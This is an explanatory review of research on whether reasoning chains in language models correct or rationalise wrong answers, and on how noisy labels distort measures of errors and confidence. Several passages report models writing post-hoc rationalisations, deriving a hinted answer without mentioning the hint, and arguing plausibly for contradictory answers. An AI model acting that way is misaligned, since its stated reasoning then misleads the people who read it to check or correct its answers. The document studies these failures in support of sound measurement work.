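# Do confident chains of reasoning revise or rationalise wrong answers when labels are noisy?

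## The question and the claims it contains

A language model can answer a question directly or, if asked to work step by step, write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or chain. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, chains emerged in 2022 as a prompting trick that improved answers to simple logic and maths problems. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write chains unprompted. Developers usually train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

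Chains of reasoning raise accuracy on many tasks. They also look like a record of how the model reached its answer, but better accuracy doesn't show that they are one. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the text need not match what goes on inside the model, and that much of it is unnecessary.

The gap matters most when the answer is wrong. People who read a chain to decide whether to trust an answer hope it will reveal any mistake or, better, that the model will correct the mistake along the way. But a model can start out strongly favouring a wrong answer and then write a chain that argues for it. The question is which of these happens when the model is confident, and whether wrong answers in the data used for its prompts, training and tests change the outcome.

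### Where a wrong label can sit

A label is the answer that a dataset gives for an item, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. This recorded label may differ from the true label, which is the correct answer. Label noise means recorded labels that are wrong, and the noise rate is their share of all recorded labels.

Widely used test sets normally contain some wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten such sets, including 2.90% for IMDB film reviews and 3.90% for Amazon reviews. An algorithm flagged possible errors, five crowd workers reviewed each one, and the researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers chose the recorded label. This standard is fairly loose, since a majority of workers agreed on the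 opposite label for only 173 of the 725 errors in the IMDB set.

Label noise affects a model differently depending on whether it is in the examples in a prompt, the data for supervised training, the reward in reinforcement learning, or the answer key of a test.

Users often put a few solved examples before a question so that the model can learn the task from them without retraining. Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, treated corrupted labels in such examples as a distinct problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a test in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was given 32 labelled sentiment examples and no instructions. It classified 98% of new items correctly when the labels were clean, but only 6% when every label was flipped, because it followed the flipped labels.

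In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce recorded answers, so every wrong label pulls it towards an error. The training data may also include chains of reasoning, and one way to produce these is to give a model the recorded answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is about the risk that such chains merely justify an answer already fixed. If that answer is wrong, the training set then contains a worked argument for a mistake. The recorded label can also leak into the text of the chains. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a model trained on unfiltered chains corrected itself 0.83 times per response, against 0.15 for a model trained on filtered chains. The paper's tentative explanation is that the unfiltered chains contained passages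 disputing the recorded diagnosis, which the model learned to imitate. If so, some of the apparent self-correction was an artefact of the labels.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several solutions to a problem, called rollouts, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the recorded label. If the label is wrong, the program rewards any rollout that reaches the same wrong answer, including the chain of reasoning that preceded it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes produces it as an answer. If no rollout matches the wrong label, all rollouts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem and the computation is wasted.

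A wrong answer key distorts a model's score without changing the model. Errors in keys also tend to persist. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from earlier ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes incorrect keys from other causes of unfair marks, namely ambiguous questions and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

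The present question concerns only wrong answers, and a researcher needs a sound answer key to identify them. Other studies of reasoning may not need one. *Lie to Me* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for models in which about 6.7% of the recorded answers are wrong. The paper examines whether a chain admits to having used a planted hint, which can be determined without the key.

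### One review, three outcomes

An invented one-line film review reads, "You could do worse than this film, but you would have to work at it." Its true label is negative. The opening is a stock phrase of mild praise, and the second half takes the praise back.

Suppose a model is asked for only the label, and its most probable answer, called its pre-chain answer, is "positive". Its confidence is how strongly it favours that answer, which researchers estimate from its probabilities, a confidence score it outputs, or how often repeated samples agree. The model then writes a chain of reasoning.

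The chain may revise the answer. Its steps are that "you could do worse" is usually faint praise and that the rest of the sentence makes a worse film hard to find. It then ends in "negative", which corrects the pre-chain answer.

The answer may instead persist, with a chain like this: "'You could do worse' is an idiom of mild approval. The rest is a joke in the same friendly tone. Positive." This could be an honest error, meaning that misreading the joke produced the answer. In that case, if someone corrected that step by hand and let the model continue from there, it would answer "negative".

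The same words could also be a rationalisation, meaning reasoning written to support an answer that something else has fixed. The model may have memorised this review with the wrong label during training, or the prompt may have contained a run of mislabelled reviews. If the step about the joke were corrected, the model would still answer "positive" and give some other reason. "Rationalisation" here describes what caused the answer and does not imply that the model had a motive.

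An honest error and a rationalisation can match word for word. They differ in whether the answer would have changed if the reasoning had been different. Researchers call a chain faithful to the degree that the stated reasoning produced the answer. Both answers are wrong in this case, but only the honest error is faithful by this standard.

Real chains show the same resemblance. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a collection of chains that human annotators marked as faithful or unfaithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) counted 281 faithful and 233 unfaithful chains among those in the collection that ended in wrong answers. None of the automatic measures they tried separated the two kinds detectably better than chance. A language model prompted to act as judge did better than chance, but less well than it did on correct answers. They also show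 two chains from a small model working on the same algebra problem. Without help, the model got the problem wrong. With a hint pointing to the correct option, it wrote a tidy derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. The model wasn't defending an error in this case, since the hinted answer was right, but a reader who saw only the second chain would have no reason to suspect it.

### How the worry arose

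The worry in its present form dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts biased towards a particular answer. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, the study showed that the models rationalised the biased answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting chains short or inserting mistakes in them to see whether the final answer changed.

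Lanham and colleagues added a caution that applies to all later work. The fact that the chain comes before the answer does not show that it caused the answer. An answer that was settled early does not prove the chain unfaithful either, since the chain may report the grounds that settled it. In the example, the model might have misread the idiom before writing anything and then given that misreading as its reason.

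### Four claims

The suspicion that confident models defend their mistakes, and that noisy labels make matters worse, bundles together four claims:

1. The more confident the pre-chain answer, the more often it survives the chain.
2. A wrong answer that survives comes with a rationalisation, not an honest error.
3. Noisy labels make this more common.
4. The pattern holds across tasks and models.

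Each of these claims can be true without the next. Confident answers could survive without any rationalisation, because a model that misreads the idiom when it answers directly may misread it again in the chain. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) gives a reason to treat survival and rationalisation separately. The study worked mainly with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on commonsense questions. Confident answers tended to stay as right or as wrong as they had been before the chain, but unfaithfulness was more common when the model was less confident.

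That seems to count against the idea that confidence leads to rationalisation, but the finding depends on how faithfulness is defined. Wan and colleagues count a failure of faithfulness when the final answer differs from the one the chain supports. A fluent rationalisation is not counted as a failure, because its chain and answer agree. Their result therefore supports the claim about survival but leaves the claim about rationalisation open.

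Rationalisation does not require deliberately added noise. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with no planted hints or corrupted labels. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions and argued plausibly for each. By the paper's criteria, this happened in 13.49% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, both since superseded. The researchers acknowledge that a question's wording may change which facts a model recalls, which would produce the same contradictions without rationalisation, but they think the evidence favours rationalisation.

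The claim about noise could also mean either that noise increases the number of rationalised errors or that it increases the share of errors that are rationalised. Suppose that wrong labels raise a model's errors from 10 in 100 answers to 20, and that half of the errors are rationalised in either case. The number of rationalised errors doubles from 5 to 10, but a given wrong answer is no more likely to be a rationalisation than before. The claim about the share is more interesting because it concerns how the model reasons when it is wrong, and a study that reports only accuracy under noise cannot test it.

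Even a real effect of this kind might be limited to one task or one model. How much a model's answer depends on its chain varies by task. Lanham and colleagues tested one large model and found that the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A finding about film reviews may therefore not apply to algebra.

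No study found so far tests all four claims together. Such a study would have to vary the noise rate, measure confidence before the chain, record whether the answer survived, and establish what produced it, on several tasks and models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers a similar subject, confidence and self-correction in reasoning models, but it flips labels only to check its own statistics. The association it reports for self-correction falls from 0.201 to 0.154 with 10% of labels flipped, and to 0.132 with 15% flipped. These drops show that label noise can weaken a measured association, but not how noise affects a model's reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies answers that models settle on before the chain begins, but mostly correct ones. It leaves both reasoning models and early commitment to wrong answers to future work.

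## What counts as a wrong answer when labels are noisy

An answer can be wrong by the true label or by the recorded label, and a study often has only the recorded labels to score with. Suppose an annotator labelled the film review from the example above positive when its true label is negative. A model that correctly answers "negative" is then marked wrong, while a model that misreads the joke and answers "positive" is marked right.

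The wrong label also makes a model that keeps the correct answer, "negative", throughout its chain seem to be defending an error. A model that switches from "negative" to "positive" seems to have corrected itself. How often this happens depends on how many labels are wrong and which items they belong to.

### Kinds of label noise

The simplest kind of label noise is uniform noise. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Researchers often add uniform noise to clean data so they know the noise rate exactly.

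With class-dependent noise, the chance of a labelling error depends on the true class. Annotators might record 35% of negative reviews as positive but only 5% of positive reviews as negative. Researchers describe this noise with a matrix that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class.

Item-dependent noise varies with the content of the item. Annotators are more likely to mislabel a sarcastic review than one that reads "I loved every minute". This kind of noise is the hardest to correct for, because whatever misled the annotators may also mislead the model.

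### Error and reasonable disagreement

Labels can also differ because an item supports more than one answer, which researchers call human label variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a way to distinguish this variation from error. They used natural language inference, a task in which a reader assumes one statement is true and decides whether a second must be true, must be false or could be either.

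Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotators initially split among "true", "false" and "could be either". On review, the person who had chosen "true" and the person who had chosen "false" both rejected their own explanations, which left only "could be either". Two of the others still found the explanation for "false" reasonable, so whether a label counts as an error or a disagreement depends partly on who is judging.

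The annotators found their own errors in 188 of the 500 items, yet an average of 1.5 labels per item remained after their review. Both figures are probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because the items came from ChaosNLI, a collection chosen for disagreement, with 100 people's answers to each item. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI to test reasoning models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model that keeps to a defensible minority reading of such an item is not defending an error, so a study of defended errors should leave the item out.

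### How noise changes the score

Suppose each item has one true label and the noise is uniform. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *n* the noise rate and *k* the number of classes.

The model's answer can match the recorded label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens for a share *a*(1 − *n*) of items, or both are wrong and happen to coincide. The model is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of items, and a share *n* of those also have wrong labels. Each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 untrue classes, so it matches the model's wrong answer with probability 1/(*k* − 1). Adding the two cases gives:

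agreement = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*) × *n*/(*k* − 1)

In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) derives the same formula, which holds only if the label errors are independent of the model's errors.

For a model with 90% accuracy on a two-class task with 20% noise, agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Out of 100 answers:

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
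|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 72, scored as right | 18, scored as wrong |
| Model is wrong | 8, scored as wrong | 2, scored as right |

Scored against the noisy labels, the model appears to make 26 errors, but it makes only 10. Of the 26 apparent errors, 18 (69%) are correct answers to items with wrong labels. The scoring also misses two real errors because they match wrong labels. Even if the model argued firmly for its answer in all 26 chains, its answer was correct in most of them.

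Class-dependent noise can leave total agreement unchanged but alter which answers are scored as wrong. Suppose the reviews are half positive and half negative, the annotators make the one-sided errors described above, and the model is 90% accurate on both classes. Agreement is still 74%, but about 16 of the 18 correct answers scored as wrong are "negative". The model would seem to have a persistent bias towards negative readings, although the bias is in the labels.

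### Why confident answers look stubborn

Uniform label noise causes the same proportion of correct answers to be marked wrong at every level of confidence. If confidence predicts accuracy, few confident answers are actually wrong, so most of those marked wrong may be correct.

An invented case shows the effect on a study of revision. Suppose a model keeps 95% of its correct pre-chain answers and 50% of its wrong ones, however confident it is. Confidence then has no effect on whether it revises an error. With two classes and 20% noise, a researcher who scores the pre-chain answers by the recorded labels would find:

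| True accuracy of the group | Apparent errors that are correct answers | Apparent errors the model keeps | Real errors the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% | 81% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 93% | 50% |

The researcher could easily conclude that confidence makes the model cling to its errors, when wrong labels have produced the whole trend.

Much lower noise rates can distort the results for the most confident answers. At 3% noise, close to the 2.9% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for IMDB film reviews, correct answers make up 22% of the apparent errors in a group with 90% accuracy and 75% in a group with 99% accuracy.

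### Label errors found with language models

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 160 items from each of four existing datasets, which record whether a text is consistent with a source. They had GPT-4 and PaLM2, both since superseded, label every item under four prompts, then averaged the models' probabilities to get a joint answer and a confidence score.

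Two of the researchers then acted as experts and relabelled the items whose recorded label differed from the joint answer. They did this without seeing the label or the joint answer, then discussed the items they disagreed on. In that discussion, 69.3% of the changes they made were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which suggests that even careful readers overlook contradictions. Annotators who also overlook them would produce class-dependent noise.

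| Dataset | Type of text | Models disagreed with label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one BEGIN item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dataset labelled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with that source. The models labelled it consistent, with a confidence of 0.98, and the experts also judged it consistent.

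Across the four datasets, when a model's answer differed from the label, the experts agreed with the model a little under half the time. But when the model's confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels that differed from its answer were wrong. If a researcher collected these high-confidence "errors" to study how models rationalise mistakes, most of them would be correct answers.

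Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%, and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. Part of this rise comes from the method, because the experts checked only items on which the two models' joint answer differed from the label, so every correction moved a label towards that answer. Mistakes that the joint answer shared with the labels were not corrected. GPT-4o, which had no part in choosing the items, also rose from 74% to 83%. This suggests that part of the rise is real, although GPT-4o may share some of GPT-4's errors.

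### When the model has learned the same errors

One model in the study, DeBERTa-v3, did worse on the corrected labels. The researchers had fine-tuned this smaller language model on other items from the same four datasets. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 73%, and it dropped from second to eighth among the nine models.

A model that has learned a dataset's systematic errors would show this pattern, because it loses credit for reproducing those errors once someone corrects the labels. The result does not prove that explanation. A second fine-tuned model, which had earlier been trained on natural language inference, stayed at 87%.

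The agreement formula fails when the model's errors are not independent of the label errors. With 20% noise and two classes, the formula predicts that a model with 80% accuracy will agree with 68% of the labels. But if the model is wrong on exactly the mislabelled items, it agrees with every label and appears to make no errors. A researcher would then mistake every defence of a wrong answer for a defence of a correct one.

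Label noise can bias a study in either direction. Independent label errors make a model appear to revise wrong answers less often than it does, while label errors that the model has learned hide its mistakes, because its wrong answers match the labels. Training on the same data is the usual reason to suspect shared errors, but the model and the annotators may also have misread the same idiom.

### Estimating calibration from noisy labels

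Wrong labels also distort measures of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually estimate calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Label noise changes the measured accuracy but not the model's confidence. In the example above, a group of answers with 90% confidence and 90% true accuracy would agree with the labels only 74% of the time, so the model would look overconfident by 16 points.

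A researcher who knows the noise rate can reverse the formula:

estimated accuracy = (agreement − *n*/(*k* − 1)) / (1 − *n* − *n*/(*k* − 1))

In the example, this gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and the gap disappears. Penso corrects each group's accuracy this way, then averages the gaps to get a noise-adjusted calibration error. This requires only the noise rate, so nobody has to identify the wrong labels. For class-dependent noise, Penso's method uses the full matrix of error probabilities instead of the single rate.

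Penso tested the adjustment on medical image classifiers with 20% uniform label noise. The tests used temperature scaling, which fits a single number that makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme. For one skin-lesion classifier, fitting this number to the noisy labels raised the calibration error from 3.5% to 18.8%. The noise had made the classifier look overconfident, so the fit lowered its confidence too far. The noise-adjusted fit gave a calibration error of 3.0%, compared with 2.0% for a fit to clean labels.

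The adjustment depends on a good estimate of the noise rate. On a chest X-ray dataset dominated by one class, Penso had to estimate this rate from the data and could not do so reliably. At 5% noise, the adjusted fit had an error of 12.8%, compared with 5.9% when the noise was ignored.

Higher noise rates also make the estimated accuracy more sensitive to chance. With two classes, a chance fluctuation of one point in agreement changes the estimate by 1.7 points at 20% noise and by 5 points at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information about accuracy. In *LWCal* (2026), a different method of calibrating with noisy labels did well at 10–30% noise but became unreliable at 40%.

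Collecting more labels does not necessarily help either. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that neither adding more items nor taking a majority vote among annotators removes the bias in general. They tested this on photographs that three people had each labelled and that also had separate reference labels. When they recalibrated a model to the average of the three people's labels, its calibration error fell from 2.8% to 0.5% measured against those labels, but rose measured against the reference labels. Their own correction improved calibration measured against the reference labels.

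That correction assumes that annotators' error rates do not vary with the model's score among items with the same true label. Penso makes a similar assumption about the model's predictions. Both assumptions fail when the model is confidently wrong about the items that misled the annotators.

### Scoring revision against verified labels

Even a perfect adjustment for label noise recovers only averages. Researchers must know whether a particular answer was wrong to tell whether the chain of reasoning corrected an error or defended it. They should therefore measure revision by scoring the answers before and after the chain against the same verified labels.

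Researchers should check the model's apparent successes as well as its apparent errors, or at least a random sample of the successes. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the recorded label, the answer looks correct, and training on wrong labels is likely to produce such errors. Checkers should not see the model's answer or its chain of reasoning, since a persuasive chain might influence their judgement.

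Annotators also need enough skill for the task. Nahum and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 400 items, and the workers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Of the items that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

A study that adds noise on purpose needs a noisy set of labels and a verified set. Researchers should use the noisy set in the model's prompts, training data or rewards, and the verified set to decide which answers were wrong and which revisions were corrections.

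## How confidence is measured and what reasoning does to it

Verified labels show which answers are wrong, but not how confident the model was in them. Researchers measure this confidence in several ways, and a chain of reasoning can raise one measure while leaving another unchanged.

### Measures of confidence

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The most direct measure of confidence, answer probability, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

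answer probability = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …

If an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.73. A one-token answer with the same token probability scores 0.9. Researchers can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiating the result, which gives 0.9 for both answers.

Answer probability also understates confidence when the model could word the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model classifying a film review gives a probability of 0.5 to "negative" and 0.4 to "unfavourable". Together, these equivalent answers have a probability of 0.9, but the most probable one scores only 0.5.

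Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible answers, and researchers also use it to predict whether an answer will survive the chain. For *k* options, normalised entropy is:

normalised entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

Normalised entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if every option is equally likely. If the model assigns a review a probability of 0.9 of being positive and 0.1 of being negative, normalised entropy is 0.47. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08.

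Entropy can obscure how close the second most likely answer is to the top one. For example, a model might give its top answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.7. If one other option has the remaining 0.3, normalised entropy is 0.44. If the other three have 0.1 each, it is 0.68. The lower entropy makes the model look more confident in the first case, although its second most likely answer is three times as probable there.

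Stated confidence is what the model reports when someone asks. Researchers may request a number from 0 to 100, or ask whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

stated confidence = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", its confidence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number also works with commercial models whose developers do not disclose token probabilities. But that number is generated text, and Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) caution in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that it may reflect training patterns, the wording of the request or the fluency of the preceding chain of reasoning.

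Researchers measure agreement by sampling several answers to the same question and counting the share that match the most common one. If eight of ten samples are "positive", agreement is 0.8. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it picks up rival answers that a single sample would miss. It cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers score 1.0. It also requires generating ten chains instead of one.

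A probe is a small classifier that estimates confidence from hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train it on hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong, so that it learns to tell the two apart. They can apply it partway through a chain of reasoning, before the model has answered. A probe shows what information about correctness the hidden states contain, which may differ from how strongly the model favours its answer.

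Training a probe also requires labels. If some are wrong, the probe may learn to predict the recorded label instead of the truth. A developer could then retrain a model to state the confidence that a probe finds in its hidden states. This might make stated confidence more informative, but the model would also learn the probe's mistakes, including any caused by wrong labels.

### Calibration and ranking

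Researchers call the grouped calibration error described earlier expected calibration error (ECE). Its formula is:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − mean confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
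| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points. Mean confidence is 83.5% and overall accuracy is 73%, so the overall gap is also 10.5 points. The ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, but it would be larger if some groups were overconfident and others underconfident, because those errors cancel out in the overall gap but not in the ECE.

If a researcher looks only at wrong answers, accuracy is zero in every group, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. A rise in ECE on these answers means that the model has become more confident in its errors.

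A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 73% confidence for every answer and gets 73% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also test how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The prediction rejection ratio measures how quickly errors disappear as researchers discard the least confident answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

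### Confidence before, during and after the chain

Confidence before the chain depends only on the question. During the chain it also depends on the reasoning written so far, and afterwards on the whole chain. These values can differ a great deal and may refer to different answers.

Suppose that, before any reasoning, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the film review and "negative" a probability of 0.2. One chain of reasoning supports "positive" and raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.98. Another takes the joke into account and switches the answer to "negative", raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.98. Confidence in the final answer rises in both cases, so high confidence after reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning supported the model's initial answer.

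Answer probability after a chain also reflects only that chain. To find how likely the model is to give an answer when it reasons, a researcher has to average over the chains it might write:

*P*(answer with reasoning) = average over chains of *P*(answer given the question and that chain)

If half the chains lead to "positive" and half to "negative", and the model gives each chain's conclusion a probability of 0.98, then the model looks almost certain after any single chain, even though it gives each answer half the time over many chains. Measuring how often the sampled answers agree would reveal this split, but averaging the probability the model gives to each chain's own answer would still produce 0.98.

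Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, traced how confidence rises through a chain of reasoning in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without a chain. Its confidence in the wrong answer climbs sharply as the reasoning converges on 3, and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

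### Why answer probability rises even when the answer is wrong

Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. By the time a model gives its final answer, its chain of reasoning has usually already implied it. The answer's probability then mainly measures how well the answer fits the chain, and it can fit perfectly even when both are wrong.

The researchers tested four open models on four sets of questions about images, with and without prompting them to reason step by step. They also tested a version of one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, that its developers had trained to reason. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The lower three rows give the prediction rejection ratio, which scores how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones.

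| | No chain | Prompted chain | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single answers | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The version trained to reason was the most accurate, but its answer probability barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement improved as reasoning increased, though not on every task. When Qwen3-VL-8B identified cat and dog breeds in photographs, a chain of reasoning lowered the ranking score for agreement from 0.53 to 0.26 and did not raise accuracy.

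The researchers sorted answers by whether they were right without a chain of reasoning and whether they were right with one, to see if confidence rose only where the chain had helped. Answer probability tended to rise in all four groups, including answers that were wrong both times. Stated confidence and agreement showed no such general rise.

Another model, InternVL3-9B, showed the effect on MathVista without a gain in accuracy. Its accuracy was 63.7% without a chain and 62.6% with one, but the chain raised the ECE of its answer probability from 4.7% to 20.0% and lowered the ECE of its agreement from 17.9% to 12.5%. A prompted chain improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 pairings of a model and a dataset, and worsened the calibration of answer probability in 13 of them.

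Welch and colleagues tested their explanation on about 3,900 chains whose reasoning contained the final answer. They masked each appearance of the answer and recomputed its probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's score of 0.50 without a chain. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop in the ranking score on these questions therefore came from the chain already naming the answer.

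These were questions with short factual answers. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because the masks removed steps that the mathematics needed, so the test is harder to interpret there. The researchers also report an extreme form of the effect when a model reasons and answers repeatedly within one conversation. Each round adds another statement of the answer to the conversation, and the next round builds on it.

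A high answer probability after a chain of reasoning is weak evidence that the model is defending a wrong answer. The probability would be as likely to be high after a genuine misreading of the film review as after a rationalisation, because both chains end by pointing to "positive". Answer probability before the chain does not have this problem.

### When longer reasoning raises stated confidence

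Commercial reasoning models often let users set how much the model reasons, so researchers can vary the length of reasoning on the same questions. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* with o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded. They asked each model to state its confidence at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions, ranging from school science to graduate-level research.

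On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The gains came where reasoning helped the models find the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy rose a little but calibration got worse, with ECE rising by much more than accuracy.

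Mei and colleagues then looked only at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions rose from low to high effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since accuracy on them was zero, the models' mean stated confidence in their wrong answers rose by the same amounts.

A model's overall calibration can improve even as it becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at low effort and states 85% confidence in each answer. At high effort, it gets 75 right and states 90% confidence in each. Its overconfidence falls from 25 percentage points to 15, although it is more confident in every answer it still gets wrong.

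Mei and colleagues scored the models against the benchmarks' own answer keys, so some of the questions missed at every level may have wrong labels. Part of the increase could therefore come from right answers that were marked wrong.

In the published version, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that on hard problems a model's token probabilities concentrate on the most likely path, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. They could not check this because they had no access to these probabilities.

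The researchers found that the way a model reads a chain affects the confidence it reports. In one example, they asked a model what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It reasoned from rough biographical dates to 1961 and stated 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. When the researchers gave the chain to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to identify flaws, the copy noted that the answer relied on inexact guesses and put its confidence at 20%.

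Across three hard datasets, this kind of critical review improved calibration for o3-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but Claude became more overconfident, giving nearly twice as many ratings between 90% and 95%. Asking a model for flaws may also lower its confidence in sound answers, so a lower rating doesn't by itself show that the model has recognised its error. Still, the Serra example shows that a chain written to support an answer can contain visible reasons to doubt it.

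Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make a stronger claim about reasoning length in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists label each finding with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels of 300 statements, asked models to predict them, scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the averages.

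Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, predicting how firmly experts had classified substances as causes of cancer, its overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens. With only 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the early gain may be chance. The clearest result is that a modest amount of reasoning raised the predictions without making them more accurate.

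The study measures how a model estimates scientists' confidence, not how confident it is in its own answers. Gemini could label a statement "high confidence" and still have low confidence in that label. Lacombe and colleagues found a bias in the model's answers, which may or may not have the same source as a model's overconfidence that its answers are right.

### When longer reasoning lowers it

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models stated less confidence when they reasoned for longer. Its tasks required every solution to a problem instead of a single answer. One task was to list every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a target, and the other was to list every timetable that satisfies a set of constraints.

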